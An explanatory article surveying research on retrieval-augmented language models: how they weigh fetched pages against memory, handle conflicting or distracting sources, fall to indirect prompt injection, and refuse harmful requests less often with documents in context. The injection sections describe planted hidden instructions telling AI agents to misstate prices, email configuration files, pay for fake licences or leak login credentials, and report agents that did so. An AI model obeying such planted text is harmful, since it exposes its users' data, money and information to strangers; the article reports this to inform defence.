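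The evidence is mixed on whether models resist the page more when they are confident. Llama followed a false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong unaided and 57% of those it had got right. But Jeripity Venkata also cites work by Marjanović and colleagues (2024) that found practically no correlation between resistance and a common measure of uncertainty, how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The changeability of the fact was a better predictor. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about changing or disputed facts than about stable ones, which is unfortunate because changing facts are the main reason to search.

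Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used 225 facts that had really changed after the models' training, rather than invented changes. In one test, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna usually did better, and 93.5% of the answers it gave to open questions were correct.

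Models gave outdated answers less often when they read the page. When seven model configurations received identical search results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets (the short extracts in a list of results) were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. The snippets often contained old information, so the model's memory was not always the source of the error. For 70% of the athletes who had changed clubs, at least one snippet named the old club.

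The researchers then put the right page into the prompt. This reduced the number of times Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated claim about a player's club from 14 out of 50, when it had to find the page itself, to zero. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors out of 49 to 8. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and in Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club ranked above the old one in the later layers until the last few, where the order reversed. The prompt in that experiment also stated the old club, so the old club had support from the text as well as from the model's memory.

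### Giving the page more weight

A developer can also shift the balance as the model chooses each token. Context-aware decoding, a method from Shi and colleagues (2024), calculates the model's probabilities twice, once with the fetched text $D$ and once without it. It then strengthens whatever the text changed:

$$p_a(y \mid x, D) \;\propto\; \frac{p(y \mid x, D)^{1+a}}{p(y \mid x)^{a}}$$

The number $a$ sets the strength. With $a = 0$ the model behaves as usual, and larger values favour the page more. (Setting $a = -1$ would leave memory alone.)

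Take the bridge again, with invented figures. From memory, the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.8 and 1921 a probability of 0.2. With a page in its context that says 1921, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55. With $a = 1$, the scores are

$$1912:\ \frac{0.45^2}{0.8} \approx 0.25 \qquad\qquad 1921:\ \frac{0.55^2}{0.2} \approx 1.51$$

Dividing each score by their sum gives 1912 a probability of about 0.14 and 1921 about 0.86. With the page in the prompt, 1921 had been only slightly more likely than 1912. The method turns this into a clear preference because the page made 1921 much more likely than it was from memory alone.

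The formula does not account for whether the page is right. If 1921 is a typing error, context-aware decoding turns a nearly even split into confidence in the wrong answer. Using the same value of $a$ for every page makes the model more likely to accept both corrections and errors.

But a model can be harder to mislead without being harder to correct. In *ClashEval* (2024), when only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o gave the page's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. When only the page was right, both models accepted its answer in about 90% of cases. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that a model can learn to tell good pages from bad ones, which is impossible with a fixed $a$.

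### When the pages disagree

Suppose the homeowner's search returns a newspaper report that a court cleared Marrow Lane Roofing, and three forum posts that call the firm a fraud. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied conflicts of this kind in 13 open-weight models. The study used invented people and organisations, so the models had no memory of them, and attributed each version of a fact to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

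This preference reversed when the social media version appeared twice, under two account names. All the models then favoured it over the government's version. When both copies carried the same account name, the average shift was nearly as large (30 points instead of 34). When one copy appeared with both account names above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The models were responding to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many accounts it was attributed to. Instructing them to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases not enough.

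Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found something similar with real web pages on contested yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of one opposing page eventually reversed the answers of four models in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for separate opposing pages. But repetition does little to make answers more accurate. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), five varied documents raised correctness from 41.7% to 64.7%, even though none of them stated the answer directly, while duplicates and paraphrases made no significant difference. If the second and third forum posts are copies of the first, they give the homeowner no new information but may still change the model's answer.

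The content of a page affects how much weight the model gives it, too. Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models pages that argued yes and pages that argued no, and found that a page's relevance to the question influenced the models much more than signs of quality a careful reader would look for, such as scientific references.

Studies disagree about the effect of the order of material in the prompt. Naphade found an advantage for the pages that came first, whereas *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found one for whatever came just before the question. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), swapping two documents hardly changed how often the model followed a given one (50% and 52%). But individual answers can flip in opposite directions and leave such an average almost unchanged. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found that reversing the order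 of two conflicting biomedical documents changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model.

The order of documents may matter most when little else distinguishes them. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, found that a small version of Google's Gemma 4 favoured the first of two documents, especially when their wording was identical. Presenting a source as an official guideline or a fresh update had about four times as much effect as its position.

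Users often can't tell when sources conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly ignored contradictions and gave a single answer, and several favoured information in the language of the prompt. Schuster and colleagues offered 13 models the option "Can't be answered", the sensible choice when two unattributed versions were equally plausible, but seven gave it an average probability below 3%. The homeowner would then read a verdict on the firm without learning that the sources disagreed.

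### The right page beside a similar one

A model can also find the right document and answer from a different one. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Seekr, an AI company, tested two older open-weight models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Given only the right year's statement, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly. When statements from other years were included, its accuracy fell to 85.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When the system had to find the statement itself, accuracy on the questions answered dropped to 37.1% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen, mostly because the search picked the wrong record.

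That is a small test by a company with products to sell, but Hu and colleagues found the same kind of error in stronger models. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then asked again with only the right pages. If the model now succeeded, they asked once more with both the right pages and the other pages the search had retrieved. If it failed this time, the other pages had misled it. This was the main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ahead of failing to find the right page.

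This appears to contradict Suzgun and colleagues, who blamed retrieval for most errors on news questions and misreading for very few. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies classify errors. Suzgun and colleagues classed an answer from a page with the right subject but different details as a retrieval failure, whereas Hu and colleagues would count it as distraction if the right page made no difference. Hu and colleagues also drew many of their questions from a set whose writers had revised each one until leading models consistently failed, so their results are better evidence about hard questions than about everyday ones.

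They then chose the pages in advance to see which kinds did the most harm. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini, which received about the same amount of misleading text in every condition except the first.

| Pages in the context | Correct |
|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Plus outdated pages and similar pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
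| Plus deliberately false or redated pages, with suspicious web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

A page might answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, such as giving the United States record instead of the world record. If that page is newer than the right one, a model that chooses only by date will use it.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, found a much smaller effect. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly when given only the right document, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7% with four on a similar topic. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the similar documents did no more harm than the unrelated ones. The results probably differ because Hu and colleagues chose pages that supported a different answer, while the documents in *MUDDLE* only had to share the topic.

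### Why neither rule is safe

A model that always followed the page would repeat every typing error, outdated article and planted falsehood it retrieved. Always relying on memory instead would lose the gains in the first table, and the model would still name Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive.

How far a page should change an answer depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1912 or 1921, memory makes 1921 one quarter as likely as 1912, and a page that says 1921 is right with probability $r$. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of 1921 become

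$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If the page comes from a source that is right 90% of the time, 1921 has a probability of about 0.69 and the model should follow the page. If the source is right 60% of the time, the probability is only 0.27 and the model should keep to 1912. A second, independent page of the same quality would raise it to 0.36, but a copy of the first should leave it at 0.27. The probability given to the remembered answer also needs adjusting, because a fact the model learned correctly, such as who runs a company, may have changed since.

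The model has to estimate $r$ from the page, which is difficult because the signs it uses are easy to fake. When Hu and colleagues swapped web addresses between true and false pages but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping dates between current and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3 points. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to judge each page's relevance and reliability before answering raised its score from 43.1% to 57.6% in the condition with false pages and visible addresses. The same procedure lowered the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open-weight model, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

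A model can also report the disagreement instead of settling it. In about a quarter of the records Abbas and colleagues collected from Qwen2.5-14B, the model gave both the altered value from the page and the value it remembered, and added that the source seemed wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. An answer that gave the homeowner both the newspaper's report of the court's decision and the forum's accusations would be more useful and easier to check than a one-word verdict.

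## Instructions hidden in the pages a model reads

A fetched page can contain instructions as well as claims. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that Saxton published to test his own AI system. The visible text listed the price of the service as £52 a year. The page also contained six instructions for AI assistants, most of them invisible in a browser. One was to tell the user that the service was free, and another was to email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address. The software that converts web pages into text dropped two of the six and passed the other four to the model, with nothing to distinguish them from the page's ordinary content.

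Indirect prompt injection is text in a fetched page that the model treats as an instruction, even though it came from neither the user nor the developer. Many writers also use the term for attempts that fail, so a count of injections on the web may include unsuccessful attacks.

### One sequence of tokens

The formula for a retrieving system, $p(y \mid x, D)$, lists the prompt $x$ and the fetched text $D$ separately. In practice, the program joins them into one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the calculation gives $x$ priority over $D$. Developers put tags around each part to mark it as the developer's instructions, the user's message or the output of a tool such as web search. But the tags are tokens too, and they affect how the model treats each part only to the extent that it was trained to use them.

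The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data. Engineers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). A language model has no equivalent separation, because its instructions and the text it reads are both ordinary language.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models track who is speaking. They put identical passages of web text inside each kind of role tag, so that wording gave nothing away, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. The researchers then took text that read like a user's request and tagged it as tool output. In one model, the classifier gave it an 88% probability of being the user's and 9% of being tool output.

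This suggests that models identify the speaker largely by style, which anyone who writes a web page can imitate. When the researchers reworded one type of attack in a plainer style but kept its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

A stranger can inject instructions into a retrieving system by putting them on a page that the system will fetch. Injected instructions can reach a closed-book model only through the user, who may try to override the developer's rules or paste in a hostile email without noticing what it contains.

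Researchers noticed the direct form first. Rijo reports that the company Preamble privately warned OpenAI about it in May 2022 and that Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September. Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) that an attacker could plant instructions in content that an application would later retrieve, without ever using the application.

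### What an injected instruction can do

If the system can only write answers, the worst result is a distorted answer. A competitor of Marrow Lane Roofing might hide a note in a review page telling AI assistants to warn customers away. Criminals have tried something similar with a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found hidden text on the fake site telling AI agents to treat it as the authoritative site and rank it first. Zscaler tried the site on 26 models. Two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it legitimate, but neither did so when it could compare the fake with the genuine site.

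If the context also contains private material, an injected instruction can cause a leak. EchoLeak, a flaw made public in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. A single crafted email could make the assistant send data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta".

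A system that can act for its user can do more direct damage. Zscaler also found a fake documentation page for a programming library, with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Four of the 26 models made the payment. Another security company, LayerX, used a web page to persuade six AI browsers and browser extensions that they were playing a game. All six, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension, copied a user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

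LayerX used a harmless file and Zscaler ran its own agent in a sandbox, so neither result shows that anyone lost money or passwords. Both companies sell security products, but their demonstrations are still good evidence that the systems would have followed the hidden instructions, because the companies recorded them doing so.

### How common hidden instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) ran the largest study so far, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for about 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Search results aren't a random sample of the web, but if they were, a system that read 20 pages per question would encounter such a page about once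 in 6,200 questions. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, but the criminals behind the two campaigns that Zscaler found had pushed their pages up the search rankings.

Two further search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half, 8,894, were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to make it reveal that it was a machine. Only 1,521 were meant to promote or protect someone's reputation, and only 13 to extract data. Some instructions fall into more than one group. Because 54 templates account for 95% of the total, many site owners are presumably copying one another.

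A Google scan published in April 2026 similarly found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, with a few crude malicious examples. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, but cases this rare would still be rare after a rise of that size. Forcepoint, another security company, also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but it found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling.

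Some instructions are in the headers, technical data that a server sends with a page and that browsers never display. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, checked the headers of 217 million responses from September 2026 and found injection attempts from 30 sites, 22 of them pranks.

All these scans probably undercount hidden instructions because they relied on known phrases and an archive that leaves out most social media. They would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to particular AI agents.

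Few of the instructions work. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 at random and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The closed-weight models followed the instructions in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open-weight models did so in 4.2%. Plain text was the riskiest format. Across all models, they followed the instructions in 3.9% of plain-text runs, compared with 1.1% when the page kept its HTML code. The code often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. In six runs, the model correctly identified the injected instruction but still followed it.

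### Success rates against determined attackers

People who test and refine their attacks do better than pranksters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated tasks, such as sorting email or fixing code, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attacks, which real attackers usually can't.

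An attack success rate means little without knowing how strong the attacks were and how many attempts the attacker had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan test, which used "very strong" attacks, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the attacker's chance of success rose to 63% with 100 attempts.

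Newer models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition. Gray Swan and its partners chose these attacks because each had worked on several models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, $1-(1-p)^{15}$, if every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success.

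| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Expected within 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The measured success rates are lower than they would be if each attempt were independent, probably because the successes cluster in a few tasks where the model is weak. An attacker who finds one of these tasks may succeed repeatedly, while one who has failed ten times on another task will probably keep failing. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, though the attacks came from an outside competition.

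Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 tasks. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, it had a 17.8% chance of being breached on the first attempt and a 78.6% chance by the 200th. Against Opus 5, the automated attacker succeeded in 1 of 14 tasks of this kind.

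Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get many attempts at the same target. But an attacker who puts an instruction on a public page gets a new attempt with every system that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.2% of them obey, the attacker has 200 victims. The 0.2% is an average over many attacks, so the rate for one particular page could be close to zero or close to 100%.

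Most of these tests use simulated tasks instead of finished products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public contest that offered large prizes for attacks on agents already in commercial use.

### Defences and what they leave open

In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, the user's requests second and third-party text last. Rijo describes the result as "a preference, not a partition", since the model still has to work out which text came from whom. Ye and colleagues think that models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar ones. They cite work from 2025 in which human attackers regularly achieved success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Opus 5, released later, is much more resistant,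 but its developer, Anthropic, warns that tests with a fixed set of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Ranking by source is also limited because users often want a model to follow a page's instructions. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the program's documentation. In Andrews's tests, Claude models ignored instructions in page headers by default but obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

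Filters are a second line of defence. Anthropic scans tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and in some products a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions. In the coding test, scanning cut the number of tasks in which an attack on Opus 5 succeeded from 13 to 4. In a web browsing test with 129 scenarios, the two filters together cut the attack success rate from 3.7% to zero, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison has argued that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That seems right when bank details are at stake, since one successful attack is enough, but such a filter is well worth having for a question about bin collections.

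A developer can also limit the damage by separating reading from acting. For example, one model might read web pages without access to email, files or payments, and pass only a short answer in a fixed form to the part of the system that does have access. An injected instruction to email Saxton's files would reach a model that can't send email. This works even against an attack that no filter detects, but an injected instruction could still make the first model report that the bins are free. Separating the two also makes the system less useful, since many tasks require reading something and acting on it.

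The last common defence is to ask the user for confirmation. LayerX wants AI browsers to do this before they read from an account that the user is logged in to. This helps only if users understand the requests and keep reading them after they have seen many. Ordinary software should write the requests, because a model that is following an injected instruction may describe its next step as harmless. After LayerX reported its attack, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic tried a fix that LayerX says failed.

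Developers still treat prompt injection as an unsolved problem. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says it is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". Anthropic's system card lists it among the company's highest priorities, even though it reports the best results. The evidence supports this caution. Attacking the best-protected products has become much harder, but a low measured success rate covers only the attacks people have tried, and no developer has built a language model with the separation of instructions from data that fixed SQL injection.

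### Working out afterwards what happened

The victim of a successful injection may see nothing unusual. Dziemian and colleagues generally counted an attack as successful only if the final answer gave no sign of it. In one of their tasks, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. The product may log every step, but the logs are long, and the user has no reason to open one.

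A user who becomes suspicious may find that the page has changed. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the instructions they had found roughly three months earlier in the visible part of web pages' code, and about 34% were gone. Some site owners had probably edited the page, and some sites may show automated visitors different content. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, so servers can already tell agents from people. A dishonest site could therefore give the instruction to the agent and a clean page to the user who later clicks on the link. The user would need a copy of the text the model received to check whether it contained the instruction.

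Even a copy may not show who wrote the instruction. Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and in those cases a complainant could at least start with the operator. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had posted on the site, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments. If the note against Marrow Lane Roofing is in an anonymous review, the firm would have to get the reviewer's identity from the review site, which may not know it.

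## How reading affects refusals of harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, point out that this safety training mostly covers requests that come without documents. A model that reliably refuses such requests without documents might therefore behave differently with five pages of text in its context, even if nobody has tampered with those pages.

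Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to run a home-repair scam. A closed-book model would probably refuse. A retrieving system might first fetch a consumer agency's warning that describes the usual tricks so that homeowners can recognise them. The page is accurate and well meant, and it contains no hidden instructions. But the request now looks more like the system's ordinary work of answering questions from a page on the subject.

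### How much refusals weaken

An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without sources and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers when they had the paragraphs. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

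The researchers used two models to check whether the paragraphs contained the harmful answer, and both flagged harmful material in only 5.3% of the sets. The table shows how often five of the 11 models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | Closed-book | With documents judged safe | With documents judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
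| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents did the most harm per question, but they were too rare to explain the overall rise. For Llama-3-8B, the two kinds of document combine as follows:

$$0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315 \approx 0.075 + 0.017 = 0.092$$

About four fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came with documents that had passed the check. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in all 16 risk categories when it had documents, up from 7 without them. A single paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour noticeably.

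In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakening in systems that could decide whether to search. They tested four small open-weight models and GPT-4o mini with no retrieval, with Wikipedia, and with two programs for searching the open web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of the time with no retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 55% or 82% on the open web, depending on the program. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to between 85% and 89%.

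Social bias also increased. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean fewer stereotypes, Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 4.83 to 2.22 when it was given access to Wikipedia. It scored slightly higher with the web than with Wikipedia, although the paper describes a steady decline as access widens. Adding retrieval had a more consistent effect than widening access from Wikipedia to the web.

A drop in refusals can also overstate the harm. With Wikipedia, Llama 3.2 3B refused 86% of the same harmful requests instead of 98%, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5, which is within the margin of error. Many of the extra replies must have been harmless, such as an explanation of why a scam is illegal. Other models did become more dangerous. On a second set of requests, web search lowered Mistral 7B's safety score from 4.16 to 3.25, about the same as the 3.34 of a version deliberately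 modified not to refuse.

### Refusing, or failing to find the answer

Gemma-7B is the only model in the table above that became safer when it read harmless documents, but An and colleagues think it only appears safer. They gave the models ordinary questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs had nothing relevant. A model this poor at finding information in documents will also miss harmful information in them, whatever its safety training.

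In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) designed a test to distinguish when a model is unwilling to answer from when it is unable to. They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, or with random articles on harmless subjects such as gardening. Another model checked that the articles on the same topic lacked the answer. When a model was given documents, it was told to use only those.

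The table shows how often each model gave the harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

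Three automated judges also rated the answers for harm, with the majority vote deciding. When given pages on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they did closed-book, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often. Qwen gave them far more often, but the share of its answers containing the expected information hardly rose, so it was presumably supplying other harmful details.

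The random documents produced the safest results, but partly because they did not contain the requested information. When asked about a violent method without documents, Phi-4 replied that the request was inappropriate and suggested whom to contact about safety concerns. With gardening articles in its context, it replied that they did not cover the subject. That reply withholds the information, but a user who supplied a relevant article might get it. It also gives no warning or suggestion of where to find help, which matters if the user is in distress.

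The condition in which the documents contain the answer is therefore the best test of whether a model will refuse. In that condition, each of the five models gave the harmful information in at least 41% of cases.

### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested whether reading a warning like the consumer agency's leads a model to refuse, using 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages. They graded each page from 1, if it opposed what the user wanted to do, to 5, if it directly provided what the user asked for. Eight open-weight models received each request with a page's address, fetched the page and answered. GPT-4o then scored the answers from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.

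The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the behaviour, and 2.91 with a page that provided the material. The paper reports the rise from 1.80 to 2.25 as a 25% increase, which does not mean that 25% more requests succeeded. Because the scale starts at 1, the same rise is 56% when measured from the bottom of the scale. The absolute rise of 0.45 points is easier to interpret, and it was statistically reliable in five of the eight models.

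The researchers also varied when the model fetched the page. In the main test, the harmful request and the address arrived in one message. In a variant, the user first asked the model to fetch the page, and made the harmful request in the next message. Averaged over pages of all kinds, the score was 2.66 when fetching and answering were bound together and 2.44 when they were separate. Nawal and colleagues summarise the rise over the closed-book score as

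$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma s$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the model fetches and answers in one step and 0 otherwise, and $s$ runs from 0 for a page that opposes the behaviour to 1 for a page that provides the material. The averages give $\beta \approx 0.22$ and $\gamma \approx 0.66$. An opposing page fetched in one step raised the score by 0.45, which leaves about 0.23 for $\alpha$, the effect of having a relevant page at all. By this estimate, the scam warning's effect would come about equally from its subject and from the one-step fetch.

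This breakdown is rough because the pages at each level came from different websites and differed in length and authority. $\gamma$ may therefore reflect more than a page's stance on the request.

### Why the studies disagree

*RAG-Safety-Bench* suggests that relevant pages without the answer are mostly harmless, while An and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues found harm from pages that seemed benign. Much of the disagreement with Nawal and colleagues disappears when we compare only the three models that both studies tested. Nawal and colleagues found that opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but made no reliable difference to Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B. *RAG-Safety-Bench* also found that Qwen was vulnerable and the other two were not.

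The averages differ because four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen family. Those four rose by 0.70 points on average and the other four by 0.20, so the 25% figure depends heavily on older-generation models from one developer.

This can't explain the large increases that An and colleagues saw in models from several developers, but their requests were of a different kind. *RAG-Safety-Bench* contains only questions with a specific factual answer. If the instructions limit the model to its documents and the fact isn't there, the natural reply is to say so. An and colleagues also included requests for persuasive writing and for legal or financial advice, which a model can fulfil with almost any material on the subject. In one of their examples, a model used a page about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial.

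The studies also differ in how they define a safe page. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as safe unless both judges flagged it. Nawal and colleagues graded pages by whether they opposed or enabled the behaviour, but a page can oppose a scam while describing exactly how it works. When people checked these grades, they disagreed mainly over such pages. *RAG-Safety-Bench* tested whether the page answers the question, which matters most here, and found the smallest effect.

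Judging the answers also adds noise. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* agreed only moderately on individual answers, but each judge's ratings showed broadly the same trends across models and conditions.

The studies give fairly strong evidence that pages containing the answer make models much less safe, as they did for every model in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The effect of pages that are only relevant seems to depend on the model and the type of request. Repeating An and colleagues' experiment with pages that passed the stricter check would show how much of their 7.9% remains.

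### What loosens the refusal

The simplest explanation is that the model repeats an answer it finds on the page. This accounts for the largest increases, such as Llama 3.1's rise from 6.4% to 41.3%. It may be the less worrying kind of failure when the page is public, because the user could have read it without the model, but the system still saves the user the work of finding the page and picking out the useful part.

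Some of the harmful details in models' answers are not on the pages they read. Nawal and colleagues examined cases in which two Qwen models gave more harmful answers after reading an opposing page. About nine tenths of the three-word sequences in these answers did not appear on the page. On the same five-point scale, the pages averaged about 2 and the answers more than 4. The details presumably came from the models' parametric memory. In these cases the user got harmful details that neither the page nor the closed-book model would have provided.

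The page's relevance to the request appears to trigger this. When the researchers used pages on unrelated subjects instead, the average score dropped to 1.72, slightly below the closed-book score. They also chose 50 requests for which an opposing page had made Qwen2.5-7B more compliant, and measured the probability that its answer would begin with a typical refusal word. This was 0.83 without the page and 0.18 with it. It recovered to 0.65 when they replaced the page's terms for the dangerous subject with neutral ones but kept its warnings. The model was apparently responding much more to the subject than to the page's advice. The same experiment on Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results, but nobody has repeated it on other model families.

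A third explanation, suggested by Yu and colleagues, is that instructions to search and summarise lead a model to treat the request as a job to complete, so it gives less weight to whether it should help. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) offers some support, reporting that giving a model the role of a researcher suppressed the internal signals associated with refusal.

The task seems to contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because models that fetched unrelated pages had the same task and stayed near their closed-book scores. Nawal and colleagues use the term "commitment bias" for the effect of fetching and answering in one step, where a model that has fetched a page for a harmful request is less likely to refuse. They checked whether separating the two steps was safer only because the extra message gave the model another chance to refuse. Adding a harmless greeting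 before the harmful request produced about a third of the improvement, so most of it came from the separation itself.

Training a model to search does not necessarily stop it from refusing harmful requests. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that Qwen models refused about 92% of harmful requests both before and after this training, as long as nobody pushed them to search first.

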